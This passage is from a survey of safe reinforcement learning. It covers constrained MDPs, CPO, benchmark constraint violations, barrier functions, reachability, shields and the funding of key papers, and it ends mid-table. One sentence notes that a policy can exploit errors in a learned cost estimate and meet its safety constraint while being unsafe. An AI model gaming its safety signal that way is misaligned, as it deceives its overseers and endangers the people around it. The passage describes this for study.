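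Many complicated optimisation problems have a positive gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap vanishes for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), as always going slow does in the example. The proof describes each policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies are a blend of theirs. This rules out the dents in the trade-off between reward and cost that would cause a gap.

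The blending requires policies that choose at random. If the robot had to use the same route every time, the best permitted policy would earn only 4, while the lowest bound would still be 5.2, a gap of 1.2.

Given the theorem, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained RL is no harder than ordinary RL, apart from the fairly simple task of finding the multipliers. In practice, however, a neural network can only approximate the full range of policies. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the approximation error divided by 1 − γ. The loss therefore shrinks as the approximation improves, but it can be larger in tasks where the distant future matters. They also concede that most networks in use cannot represent every policy, because they output only an average action and sometimes a variance. Their proof that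 the price method converges assumes that the RL algorithm nearly solves the problem at each price.

They tested the method on a small grid where a simulated agent could reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one. The agent learned to avoid the unsafe bridge with the required 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when an exact planner found the best route for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. It shrank more slowly when the agent took only one learning step between changes to the multiplier.

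The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap when the policy must respect its limit under a range of possible probabilities. A delivery robot that must cope with both dry and icy pavements faces this kind of problem.

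### Constrained Policy Optimization

The price method gives little protection while the price is still settling. In the worked example, the robot goes fast for eight rounds before the price has any effect. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed an algorithm (CPO) that tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. It starts from a policy that already respects the limit and repeats these steps:

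1. The system runs its current policy for a while and records the rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm uses the records to estimate how small changes to the neural network's parameters would affect reward and cost.
3. It looks for the change with the largest predicted gain in reward, provided that the predicted cost stays within the limit and the new policy stays close to the old one.
4. If no such change exists, it makes a recovery step that only lowers the cost.
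5. It checks the proposed change against the recorded data and shortens it until the estimates satisfy the restrictions.

The new policy must stay close to the old one because all the data come from the old one, so predictions about very different behaviour would be unreliable. CPO measures closeness by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and keeps it below a small number δ. If x is the change in the parameters, step 3 becomes

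maximise g·x subject to (J_c − d) + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g and b are the estimated slopes of reward and cost, and the matrix H converts a change in parameters into a change in behaviour. The solution has multipliers too, but CPO calculates them afresh at each update, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts them gradually.

Achiam and colleagues proved that if an algorithm solved step 3 without approximating reward, cost and closeness in this way, the new policy's cost would be at most

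d + √(2δ)·γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε measures how far the new policy's choice of action can shift expected future cost in the worst state. This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε, so even an ε of 0.01 allows the policy to exceed its limit by 14. The practical algorithm adds estimation errors to this. Achiam and colleagues therefore built in a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned prediction of how likely the system is to enter an unsafe state soon.

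CPO performed much better in experiments than the bound guarantees. The simulated agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region, and in the other it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO approximately enforced the limit in every task. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. The ant, for example, went sharply over the limit when it learned to run, because the penalty could not rise fast enough. In the point-mass tasks, starting with a very high penalty prevented such violations but could greatly reduce the reward.

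Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties on the ant. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant incurred massive costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The delivery robot similarly switches from always going fast to always going slow when the penalty passes 6. Researchers still build on CPO, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

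### Average, probabilistic and every-step limits

CPO and the Lagrangian method usually limit an expected cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint, which differ mainly in whether they apply to an average, a probability or every step. The table applies one of each to the delivery robot, assuming that it chooses between the routes ten times per trip and makes each choice independently.

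| Constraint | Requirement | How often the robot may go fast | Average reward per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Average cost per choice is at most 0.2 | 20% | 5.2 |
| Probabilistic | At most 5% of trips include a costly action | About 0.5% | About 4.03 |
| Every step | No costly action, ever | Never | 4 |

Under the expected constraint, about 89% of trips include at least one costly action (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object to expected costs for this reason in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*. They argue that a car has to keep a safe distance at all times, and that an average spreads the danger of one moment over the whole journey.

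Constraints on expected cost remain popular because an expected cost is a sum over steps, just like the reward, so an algorithm can merge the two into r − λc. The probability that something goes wrong at least once in a trip isn't a sum of this kind. But Wachi and colleagues point out that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so an engineer who wants at most a 5% chance of an unsafe trip can limit the expected number to 0.05 and use the ordinary methods. The resulting policy may be more cautious than necessary, particularly if unsafe steps come in clusters.

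Constraints that must hold at every step are the strictest. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, engineers can express them in a CMDP by sending the system to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty after any violation. The system still has to learn what leads to failure, which may require it to fail.

### Violations on current benchmarks

Researchers usually compare these algorithms in simulation. The most widely used set of tasks for continuous movement is Safety Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), violations in its tasks include touching or moving hazards, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit. The benchmark uses budgets for expected total cost, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual limit as 25. A policy that touches a hazard in every episode can therefore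 count as safe.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used the same limit on a faster benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method for 500 million steps with each of ten random seeds. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the final policy's average cost was below 25. PPO is a standard RL algorithm that ignores cost, and the others are safe-RL methods.

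| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO-PID (a Lagrangian method with smoother price changes) | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| PPO-Sauté | 38% | 25% | 12% |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% |

PPO-Lagrangian has the best safety record here, but it earned the highest reward of any safe policy in only two of the 24 combinations of task and level, compared with eight for P3O. The methods also did much worse when learning from camera images. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods tested learned a meaningful policy from images, even without a constraint.

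Final scores don't show whether a method stayed within the cost limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured this for four of the methods on the easiest level. When a simulated humanoid had to run below a speed limit, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end. P3O's average excess during training on this task was larger than the cost limit itself. All four methods also noticeably exceeded the limit on two navigation tasks, where the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

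A trained policy can also be much less safe than the table suggests. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian to drive in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, for a million steps. In the hardest setting, 39.2% of test episodes exceeded the cost limit of 25, and 31.6% exceeded 100. The average cost must therefore have been above 30, so the method failed even to keep the average within the limit, which is all it is designed to do. In the easiest setting, 18% of episodes still exceeded the limit. The test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios, so unfamiliar roads cannot explain the failures. Tomilin and colleagues trained for 500 times as many steps, which may account for part of the difference, but a real car could not be trained for that long.

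Cost and reward also have to be read together. In *CAPSULE* (2026), one Lagrangian method earned more reward because it broke the constraints. Tetteh and Fleming found that low cost in a simulated race largely meant that the car had not travelled far, and none of their policies finished the course.

### How much data a safe policy needs

Theorists study how many trials an algorithm needs to return a good policy. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) defines two goals that they distinguish. Both require a reward close to the best possible, but "relaxed feasibility" allows the policy to break the limit slightly, while "strict feasibility" does not allow it to break the limit at all.

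*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives an algorithm for problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Under relaxed feasibility, which allows small constraint violations, the algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to reach error ε, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This matches the minimum for ordinary RL, so adding such a constraint requires essentially no extra data.

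Strict feasibility takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest policy. A small ζ leaves the algorithm little room for error. If H is 50 and ζ is 5, the formula gives a hundred times as many episodes as the one for relaxed feasibility, and halving ζ quadruples that number. Two papers extend strict guarantees to other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers problems like the worked example, where the limit applies to a long-run average, and its bound also grows as 1/ζ². *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) handles several limits at once. It also notes that ζ is hard to estimate in practice, though a cautious underestimate is enough.

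"Zero violation" has a narrow meaning in these results. Liu and colleagues guarantee, with high probability, that the *expected* cost of the algorithm's final policy is within the limit. Individual episodes can still exceed it, as can the policies the algorithm tries along the way. Their measure of total violation during training also allows cautious episodes to cancel out dangerous ones.

Avoiding violations during training usually requires prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues list earlier methods that assume a known safe policy, a known safe action in every state, or a safety function that varies smoothly. Another option is to put a safety filter between the learner and the machine. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that this can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training, with rewards that match or exceed those of standard constrained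 methods.

### Who decides what counts as a cost

The main objection to these methods is that they all take the cost signal as given. If the robot's slow route blocks a wheelchair ramp and nobody has included that in the cost, the best policy in the worked example blocks the ramp 80% of the time. The multiplier still settles at 6, the duality gap is still zero, and the records show a policy within its limit.

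Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 72 papers on safe RL and found no general definition of risk. Researchers defined risk separately for each application and often left experts in the field to work out the correct reward values.

A system could learn the cost from demonstrations. If experienced couriers keep taking a detour when a shortcut would earn more, an algorithm can infer that the shortcut has a hidden cost. But the couriers may take the detour for another reason, such as a café they like. Demonstrations also reveal little about dangers that no courier was tempted to risk.

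Another approach is to learn the cost from human feedback, as RLHF does with the reward. Wachi and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, which applies this idea to language models. However, the learned cost is only an estimate, and a policy that gets more reward by exploiting errors in the estimate will satisfy the algorithm's safety constraint even if it is unsafe.

Tetteh and Fleming tested feedback that takes fewer resources to obtain, using an existing model that scores how well an image matches a description. They hoped it could give early warning, since the simulator records a cost only once a collision happens. The model compared images of the track with sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Its scores supplemented the reward and the price update but left the simulator's own cost unchanged. In the hardest MetaDrive setting, the share of episodes with more than four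 times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in the easiest it rose from 14% to 32.7%. In the racing simulator, the scores did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision, so they gave no early warning.

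## Safe sets, safety filters and shields

Constrained RL algorithms usually learn which actions are unsafe by trying them. Control engineers instead use a mathematical model of the machine to work out its safe limits in advance. A learning system may then try any action within those limits, and a separate component intervenes when it reaches them.

### Staying inside a set of states

The safe set contains the states from which a machine can still avoid a specified harm. It is smaller than the set of states in which that harm has not occurred, because a car that has not yet hit anything may already be going too fast to stop in time.

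*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety through forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if a machine that starts in the set never leaves it. An engineer who proves this for the safe set has ruled out the harm for as long as the machine runs. The paper traces the notion of safety to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it for computer programs in 1977. Safety means that bad things do not happen and "liveness" means that good things eventually do, so a car that never leaves its garage is safe but has no liveness.

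A safety filter changes any proposed action that would take the machine out of the safe set. To do this, it needs a measure of how close the machine is to the set's edge.

### A braking car

Suppose a car is D metres from a stationary obstacle and moving towards it at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most a. The car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so

h = D − v²/(2a)

is the distance that would be left over if it braked fully now. The safe set consists of all states in which h is at least zero. With D = 50 m, v = 20 m/s and a = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop, so h is 10 m.

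A simple filter could do nothing until h reaches zero and then brake fully. Ames and colleagues instead limit how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −κh

With κ = 1 per second and h = 10 m, h may fall by at most 10 metres per second. The permitted rate shrinks along with h, so h can approach zero but never pass it. If some available action satisfies this condition in every state, h is a control barrier function. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of κh.)

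The condition becomes a limit on the car's acceleration u, where a negative u means braking. The distance D shrinks at rate v, and v changes at rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − vu/a

Substituting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(κh/v − 1)

For the car 50 m away, the limit is 5 × (10/20 − 1) = −2.5, so it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. If a learned policy proposes accelerating, the filter makes the car brake at 2.5 m/s² instead, but it leaves a proposal to brake at 4 m/s² unchanged. For machines with several controls, Ames and colleagues solve a small optimisation problem at each moment to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

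The table shows the limit at other distances, with the speed still at 20 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Limit on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +10 m/s² (no restriction in practice) |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more, so the filter always has a permitted action inside the safe set. The engineer chooses κ. At 50 m, a κ of 2 would require no braking yet, while a κ of 0.5 would require braking at 3.75 m/s².

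Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a machine stays in a set if h does not fall at the set's edge. Some later methods required that h never fall anywhere in the set. For the car, that would mean u ≤ −a, or full braking even a kilometre from the obstacle. The newer condition is much less restrictive. Ames and colleagues also prove that if any controller can keep a machine inside a closed and bounded safe set, the set's h satisfies the general form of the condition.

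Finding h is the hard part. The distance D alone does not work, because the brakes affect the speed first and the distance only later. In a general method from Ames and colleagues, the engineer picks a fallback manoeuvre, such as hard braking or swerving, calculates where it would take the machine from each state, and sets h to the smallest clearance along the way. For the car and hard braking, this gives D − v²/(2a). For a robot with many moving parts, the calculation takes a lot of computing.

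The guarantee also depends on the numbers in the formula. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the car needs 67 m to stop and will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even if it brakes fully at once. The filter still computes a margin of 10 m and requires only gentle braking. A sensor that overestimates the distance by more than 10 m also puts the car outside the safe set without any warning, and a delay of half a second uses up the whole margin. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions for a weaker guarantee, that a machine subject to disturbances stays within a somewhat enlarged version of the safe set. Engineers can allow for this by drawing the edge of the set short of the obstacle.

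### Reachability as a game against the worst disturbance

Reachability analysis computes the largest possible safe set, so nobody has to guess a formula for h. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial partly funded by NSF's cyber-physical systems program, uses the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The calculation starts from the states in which the aircraft are already too close and works backwards to find every state that could lead there despite the best possible control.

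Bansal and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. The first chooses the controls and tries to keep the aircraft apart. The second chooses the disturbance, which can be wind or the other aircraft's manoeuvres, and tries to bring them together. The second player can react to the first player's current choice but cannot foresee later ones. Real wind doesn't react to the controls, but the worst possible gusts could still occur by chance, so the guarantee has to cover them.

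The result is a value V for each state, which is the smallest safety margin the machine will ever have if both players do their best. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, give the version without a disturbance, for a machine that acts in discrete steps:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(next state) }

Here g(x) is the current margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A computer can start with V = g and apply the formula to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. States with a V of at least zero form the safe set, and the u that gives the maximum is the best escape action. Because the formula keeps only the smallest margin over time, a long safe stretch cannot compensate for one collision.

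Engineers must know how the machine moves and how large the disturbances can be. If the car's brakes may deliver anything from 4 to 6 m/s², the analysis has to assume 4, so the car must brake fully at 50 m, although it could wait until 33 m if the brakes delivered 6. The caution is much greater around people. Bajcsy and Fisac explain that engineers state the conditions under which a guarantee holds, called the operational design domain, and that without good models of human behaviour the safest choice has been to be rigidly pessimistic. Machines then often behave too cautiously even in ordinary encounters. A delivery robot that must allow for any pedestrian suddenly sprinting into its path could hardly pass anyone on a pavement.

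Reachability also takes a great deal of computation for complicated machines, because the computer calculates V on a grid of states, and each quantity needed to describe a state multiplies the size of the grid. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five quantities, while a full description of a drone's motion usually takes twelve. Researchers can sometimes split a system into smaller parts, and Bansal and colleagues report that this gives exact results for some drone models with six or ten quantities. Another method, DeepReach, trains a neural network to approximate V. It picks states at random and corrects the network wherever its values violate the equation, so it can train without knowing the correct values beforehand. But the approximation can be wrong, so engineers need a separate check before they can claim a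 guarantee.

Reachability can protect a machine while it learns. Bansal and colleagues describe a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that used reinforcement learning in flight without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. A safety filter intervened only at the edge of the safe set or when new measurements reduced confidence in the model. In one experiment the drone safely retreated from a strong external disturbance. Bansal and colleagues call this a demonstration and give no failure rates.

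### Lyapunov functions and learning

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that works like energy. The number is zero at a target state, such as a pendulum balanced upright, and positive everywhere else. A controller that always makes the number fall brings the machine to the target. Because the number only falls, a machine that starts below a given level stays below it. If every state below that level is harmless, those states form a forward-invariant safe set. In 2002, Perkins and Barto used Lyapunov functions to design the controllers their learner could choose from.

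Ames and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive for safety alone, because it also makes every lower level of the Lyapunov function invariant, so the machine can only move inwards. This suits a pendulum or a hovering drone, which has one correct state to return to. But a delivery robot whose Lyapunov function was its distance from the depot could never drive away from the depot.

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues showed how a learner can enlarge such a set. Their algorithm starts with a controller that is safe in a small region and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the machine's motion with error bars. It finds the largest region, bounded by a level of the Lyapunov function, in which the function decreases for every motion within the error bars. It then tries the actions inside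 this region whose effects the model is least certain about. The new data narrow the error bars, the region grows, and the process repeats. In simulation, the method improved a neural network's control of an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

The guarantee holds with high probability, but it requires a safe controller at the start, a suitable Lyapunov function and a correct assumption about how smoothly the machine's behaviour varies. If a robot moves from dry pavement onto ice, its behaviour changes abruptly, and the error bars may be far too narrow. The algorithm also checks a fine grid of states, so, like reachability, it is hard to apply to complicated machines.

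### Simplex and run-time assurance

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon developed in the 1990s, lets engineers use a learned controller without analysing it. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified controller serves as a backup. A switch hands control to the backup before the machine leaves the region from which the backup can recover. Engineers have to verify the backup, the switch and the region, but the complex controller can be a neural network whose workings they don't understand.

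Run-time assurance is the wider practice of monitoring a machine in operation and intervening when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs et al., 2021) introduces safety filters under this name. Hobbs leads work on safe autonomy at the Air Force Research Laboratory and previously worked there on automatic collision avoidance. One such system, on F-16 fighters, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground.

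*Physical AI* (2026) lists three requirements for safe switching: a justified recoverable region, enough lead time to cover delays, and rules for returning control without constant switching. In the car example, a switch with no delay can wait until 40 m, but one that takes half a second must start at 50 m. The backup controller also determines how cautious the system is. If the only backup is braking, the switch must treat a situation as unsafe even when swerving would avoid the obstacle. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) therefore compares three recent designs by the states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) notes that replacing an AI with a traditional system at a safety threshold works for many kinds of AI but limits their capabilities.

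A sudden switch can also be unpleasant for a person who shares control. At 20 m/s, a last-moment filter does nothing until the car is 40 m from the obstacle and then brakes fully, while the barrier filter begins to restrict the driver at 60 m. Oh and colleagues compared the two approaches with 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. Drivers with the smoother barrier filter were safer and more satisfied than drivers with no assistance. They also felt more comfortable and more in control than drivers with the last-moment filter, and the barrier filter was at least as robust. However, the smoother filter generally has to keep the car in a smaller safe set. Its value function was a neural network trained in the simulator, so the researchers didn't have to write equations for the car, but they had no proof that the values were right.

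### Shields built from logical rules

Some safety rules concern the order of events rather than distances and speeds. Engineers can write them in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) shows how to turn such a rule into a shield, a program that prevents a learner from breaking the rule. Building the shield requires the rule and a simplified model of what can happen next in each situation, but not the probability of each event.

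Suppose the delivery robot takes three seconds to cross a road, and the signal flashes for three seconds before it turns red. The rule is that the robot must never be on the road while the signal is red. A computer builds the shield as follows:

1. It lists every combination of the robot's position and the signal's state, including how long the signal has been flashing.
2. It marks the combinations that break the rule.
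3. It also marks any combination in which every available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more.
4. It blocks every action that could lead from an unmarked combination to a marked one.

The shield lets the robot enter the road while the signal is steady, but not once the flashing has begun. A robot that enters on a steady signal has just enough time to cross even if the flashing starts immediately. If that happens, the shield also prevents the robot from stopping on the road, although stopping may seem cautious.

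The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions at each step, or it can replace a forbidden action after the learner chooses it. In both cases the learner obeys the rule during training and afterwards, if the model includes everything that can happen. If one signal in the city flashes for only two seconds, the robot can be on the road when it turns red. The same can happen if a camera mistakes red for green. Large models are also a problem, because the number of combinations grows as quickly as the grid does in reachability analysis. Engineers therefore simplify the model, often by allowing for events that could never happen together, and the shield then blocks some safe actions.

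### Unreliable position estimates

All these methods require the machine's state as an input. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, tested how a reachability filter performs with noisy position estimates. They simulated a drone whose ordinary controller always steered it into an obstacle, and ran each filter 2,000 times with the same starting positions, noise and wind. With the standard filter, the drone still collided in 70.8% of runs. The filter typically intervened too late, only 0.78 m from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m.

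Their own filter includes the uncertainty of the estimate in the state and treats surprising measurements as another move by the opponent in the game. At its stricter setting, it intervened at 1.41 m, and the drone never collided. Adding a fixed margin for the typical error was much simpler and nearly as effective, reducing collisions to 0.2%. A larger fixed margin eliminated collisions but kept the drone farther from the obstacle than necessary.

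In a second simulation, in which one vehicle chased another, their filter cut the collision rate from 25–31% to 0.1–2.5%. But it intervened in at least 91% of runs, and at the highest uncertainty the area it treated as unsafe was on average 37 times as large as in the standard analysis. Paudel and Borquez had deliberately made the noise large. They proved that at any one moment when the filter certifies the vehicle as safe, the probability that it is safe is at least 98.9%, but this does not establish the same probability for a whole trip.

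### Tests on real robots

In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) rolled balls at a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, which had to avoid them using two laser scanners and onboard computers. They compared a barrier filter that acts only on the present moment, a predictive filter that plans a short path ahead, and a combination in which the barrier filter checks the predictive filter's plan. They repeated the test with a humanoid robot and a yoga ball. The table shows how often each robot avoided every ball.

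| Test | Barrier filter | Predictive filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball at 1.0 m/s | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One ball at 1.5 m/s | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Two balls at 1.0 m/s | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Three balls at 1.5 m/s | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Humanoid, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 100% | 60% | 100% |

All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per test, so small differences mean little. But the barrier filter's fall from 90% to 30% is large. Yamaguchi and colleagues' safety proof assumes that the robot accurately follows the velocities the filter commands. The filter's model lets the robot reach any velocity instantly, as if the car in the braking example could stop dead. When a ball came faster, the filter required a movement that the robot's legs could not make in time. The predictive filter failed because it updated its commands too slowly.

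Perception mattered as much as control. When a ball rolled through the scene, a map made directly from the laser points covered 11% of the occupied area, a conventional map that builds up confidence over time covered 25%, and Yamaguchi and colleagues' own method covered 98%. Even a perfect barrier filter would have had little chance of avoiding the ball with either of the first two maps.

In the master's thesis *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) tested learned reachability filters on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot had to walk to a goal with a blue bin in its way. Li generated ten arrangements of start, goal and bin and tested every filter on all of them. The filters worked directly from camera images, laser scans or both. Li trained them first in simulation and then on 157 recordings of the real robot under remote control.

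| Filter | Collisions in simulation | Real robot, before further training | Real robot, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| Laser scanner | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Both | 18% | 20% | 10% |

The simulated and real courses differed, so the columns are not strictly comparable, and each real collision changes a rate by ten percentage points. Still, the camera filter did far worse on the real robot than in simulation, while the filters with a laser scanner transferred fairly well. Even the best filter, which used both sensors and further training, did not keep the robot in the safe set Li specified. Training treated any position within 1 m of an obstacle as unsafe, but the robot's closest approach averaged 0.68 m.

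Hardware tests also expose wrong assumptions about other moving objects. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone. The researchers had trained the filters on a model in which the drone flies straight at a constant speed, but in the test it sometimes turned towards the robot. In one such scenario, the robot collided with the drone when using a standard reachability filter but avoided it when using a filter designed for uncertain systems.

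Learned filters can handle machines far too complicated to compute on a grid, but they lack the proof that made safety filters attractive. *FAITH* (2026) applies one to a humanoid with 29 joints, which regained its balance after a light push without hitting nearby boxes. According to the paper, approximations and learning errors leave the controller without a formal guarantee. The hardware tests were demonstrations without collision statistics.

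## Who paid for the landmark papers

Of twelve safe-RL papers released between 2002 and 2024, eleven acknowledge public funding. Three of four alignment papers from 2016 and 2017 do too, so public funding alone does not distinguish the two communities. A clearer difference is that all four alignment papers, but none of the safe-RL papers, acknowledge funding from an organisation concerned with the long-term effects of AI.

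The sixteen papers are prominent or typical examples, not a random sample. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote five of them. The alignment papers are too old to show how alignment research is funded now.

### American grants for safe reinforcement learning

The oldest paper, Perkins and Barto's 2002 work on Lyapunov functions, predates NSF's cyber-physical systems program by six years. Perkins and Barto thank NSF for two awards and add that their opinions are not necessarily NSF's. They also thank Sascha Engelbrecht, who started this line of research as a postdoctoral researcher in their laboratory. Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto had already proposed combining RL with Lyapunov-based control in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2000). NSF award numbers begin with the fiscal year of the proposal, which was 1999 for one award and 2000 for the other,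 so the idea and the funding date from about the same time.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017), on a drone that learned to fly without crashing, has the clearest link to the cyber-physical systems program. It acknowledges two of the program's projects, ActionWebs and FORCES. The ActionWebs award number dates from 2009, the year of the program's first competition. The subject also fits NSF's call, because the method combines a mathematical model of the drone's motion with a statistical model that the drone updates in flight.

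Even here, NSF was one of many funders. The group also received money from three Navy projects and one Air Force project under the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), for which the Defense Department chooses topics and university teams compete. Three of the six co-authors also had their own funding: Fisac from Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation, Akametalu from an NSF program for doctoral students, and Melanie Zeilinger from the European Union.

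Other grants had little to do with the papers they supported. When Achiam and colleagues developed Constrained Policy Optimization, Achiam had support from TRUST, a team working on secure computing. The NSF award behind TRUST dates from 2004, so the people who approved it were almost certainly not thinking about constraints on neural-network policies. Constrained Policy Optimization also received support from Siemens and from Berkeley Deep Drive, a company-sponsored university centre for self-driving research.

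In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel simulated a rover exploring Mars. The rover had to keep a high probability of being able to return, and it covered more ground than one without this rule, which soon got stuck in a crater. Their funders were NSF, the US Army, the Sloan Foundation's fellowship program and Intel, not NASA. They do not name the NSF program, but their award number is close to that of ActionWebs, so the award may come from the same competition.

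The acknowledgement in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) is unusually informative because Alshiekh and colleagues match each grant to particular authors. The Air Force Research Laboratory, DARPA and the Army Research Office supported the first and last of the six authors. NSF supported the last two, the Austrian Science Fund the second and fourth, and a German university program the third. No single agency commissioned the paper. Although military agencies provided some of the funding, the tests involved robots in a grid, a simulated car, a water tank and an Atari submarine game.

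Chow and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind or Google Brain, acknowledge no outside funding for their safe-RL paper. They credit Perkins and Barto with the first study of Lyapunov functions in RL. NSF had helped pay for that study 16 years earlier, so the Google researchers benefited from public funding of a kind that acknowledgements don't record.

### Funders in Europe, Canada and China

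Agencies outside the United States also funded safe RL. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), in which Berkenkamp and colleagues present a learner that enlarges its own safe region, acknowledges support from the Swiss National Science Foundation and Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC). The NSERC money was a Discovery Grant, which supports a researcher's long-term program rather than a single project. NSERC also supported Brunke and colleagues' review, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), as did two Canadian programs that fund research chairs.

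The European Union paid for part of the review by Gu and colleagues through the Human Brain Project, a very large neuroscience program. The review is mainly about algorithms for constrained RL, though it has a short passage on borrowing ideas from the brain and biology, such as how geese keep formation. Two of its authors worked at London universities, but neither it nor any other paper in the sample acknowledges a British agency.

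Chinese papers often combine a general science grant with money from a national program. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) acknowledges the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the National Key R&D Program and, as in Gu and colleagues' case, a program for brain research. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had support from a government "megaproject" on new-generation AI, a joint centre of Tsinghua University and Toyota, and Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for driver assistance. The most recent paper, *From Text to Trajectory* (2024), also acknowledges the National Natural Science Foundation.

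The table lists the funders, with grant numbers where the acknowledgements give them. The years are those of first release.

| Safe-RL paper | Year | Public funder and program | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins and Barto | 2002 | NSF (ECS-0070102, ECS-9980062) | University of Massachusetts fellowship |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 2012 | NSF (IIS-0931463); US Army (MAST program and W911NF-11-1-0391) | Sloan Fellowship; Intel |
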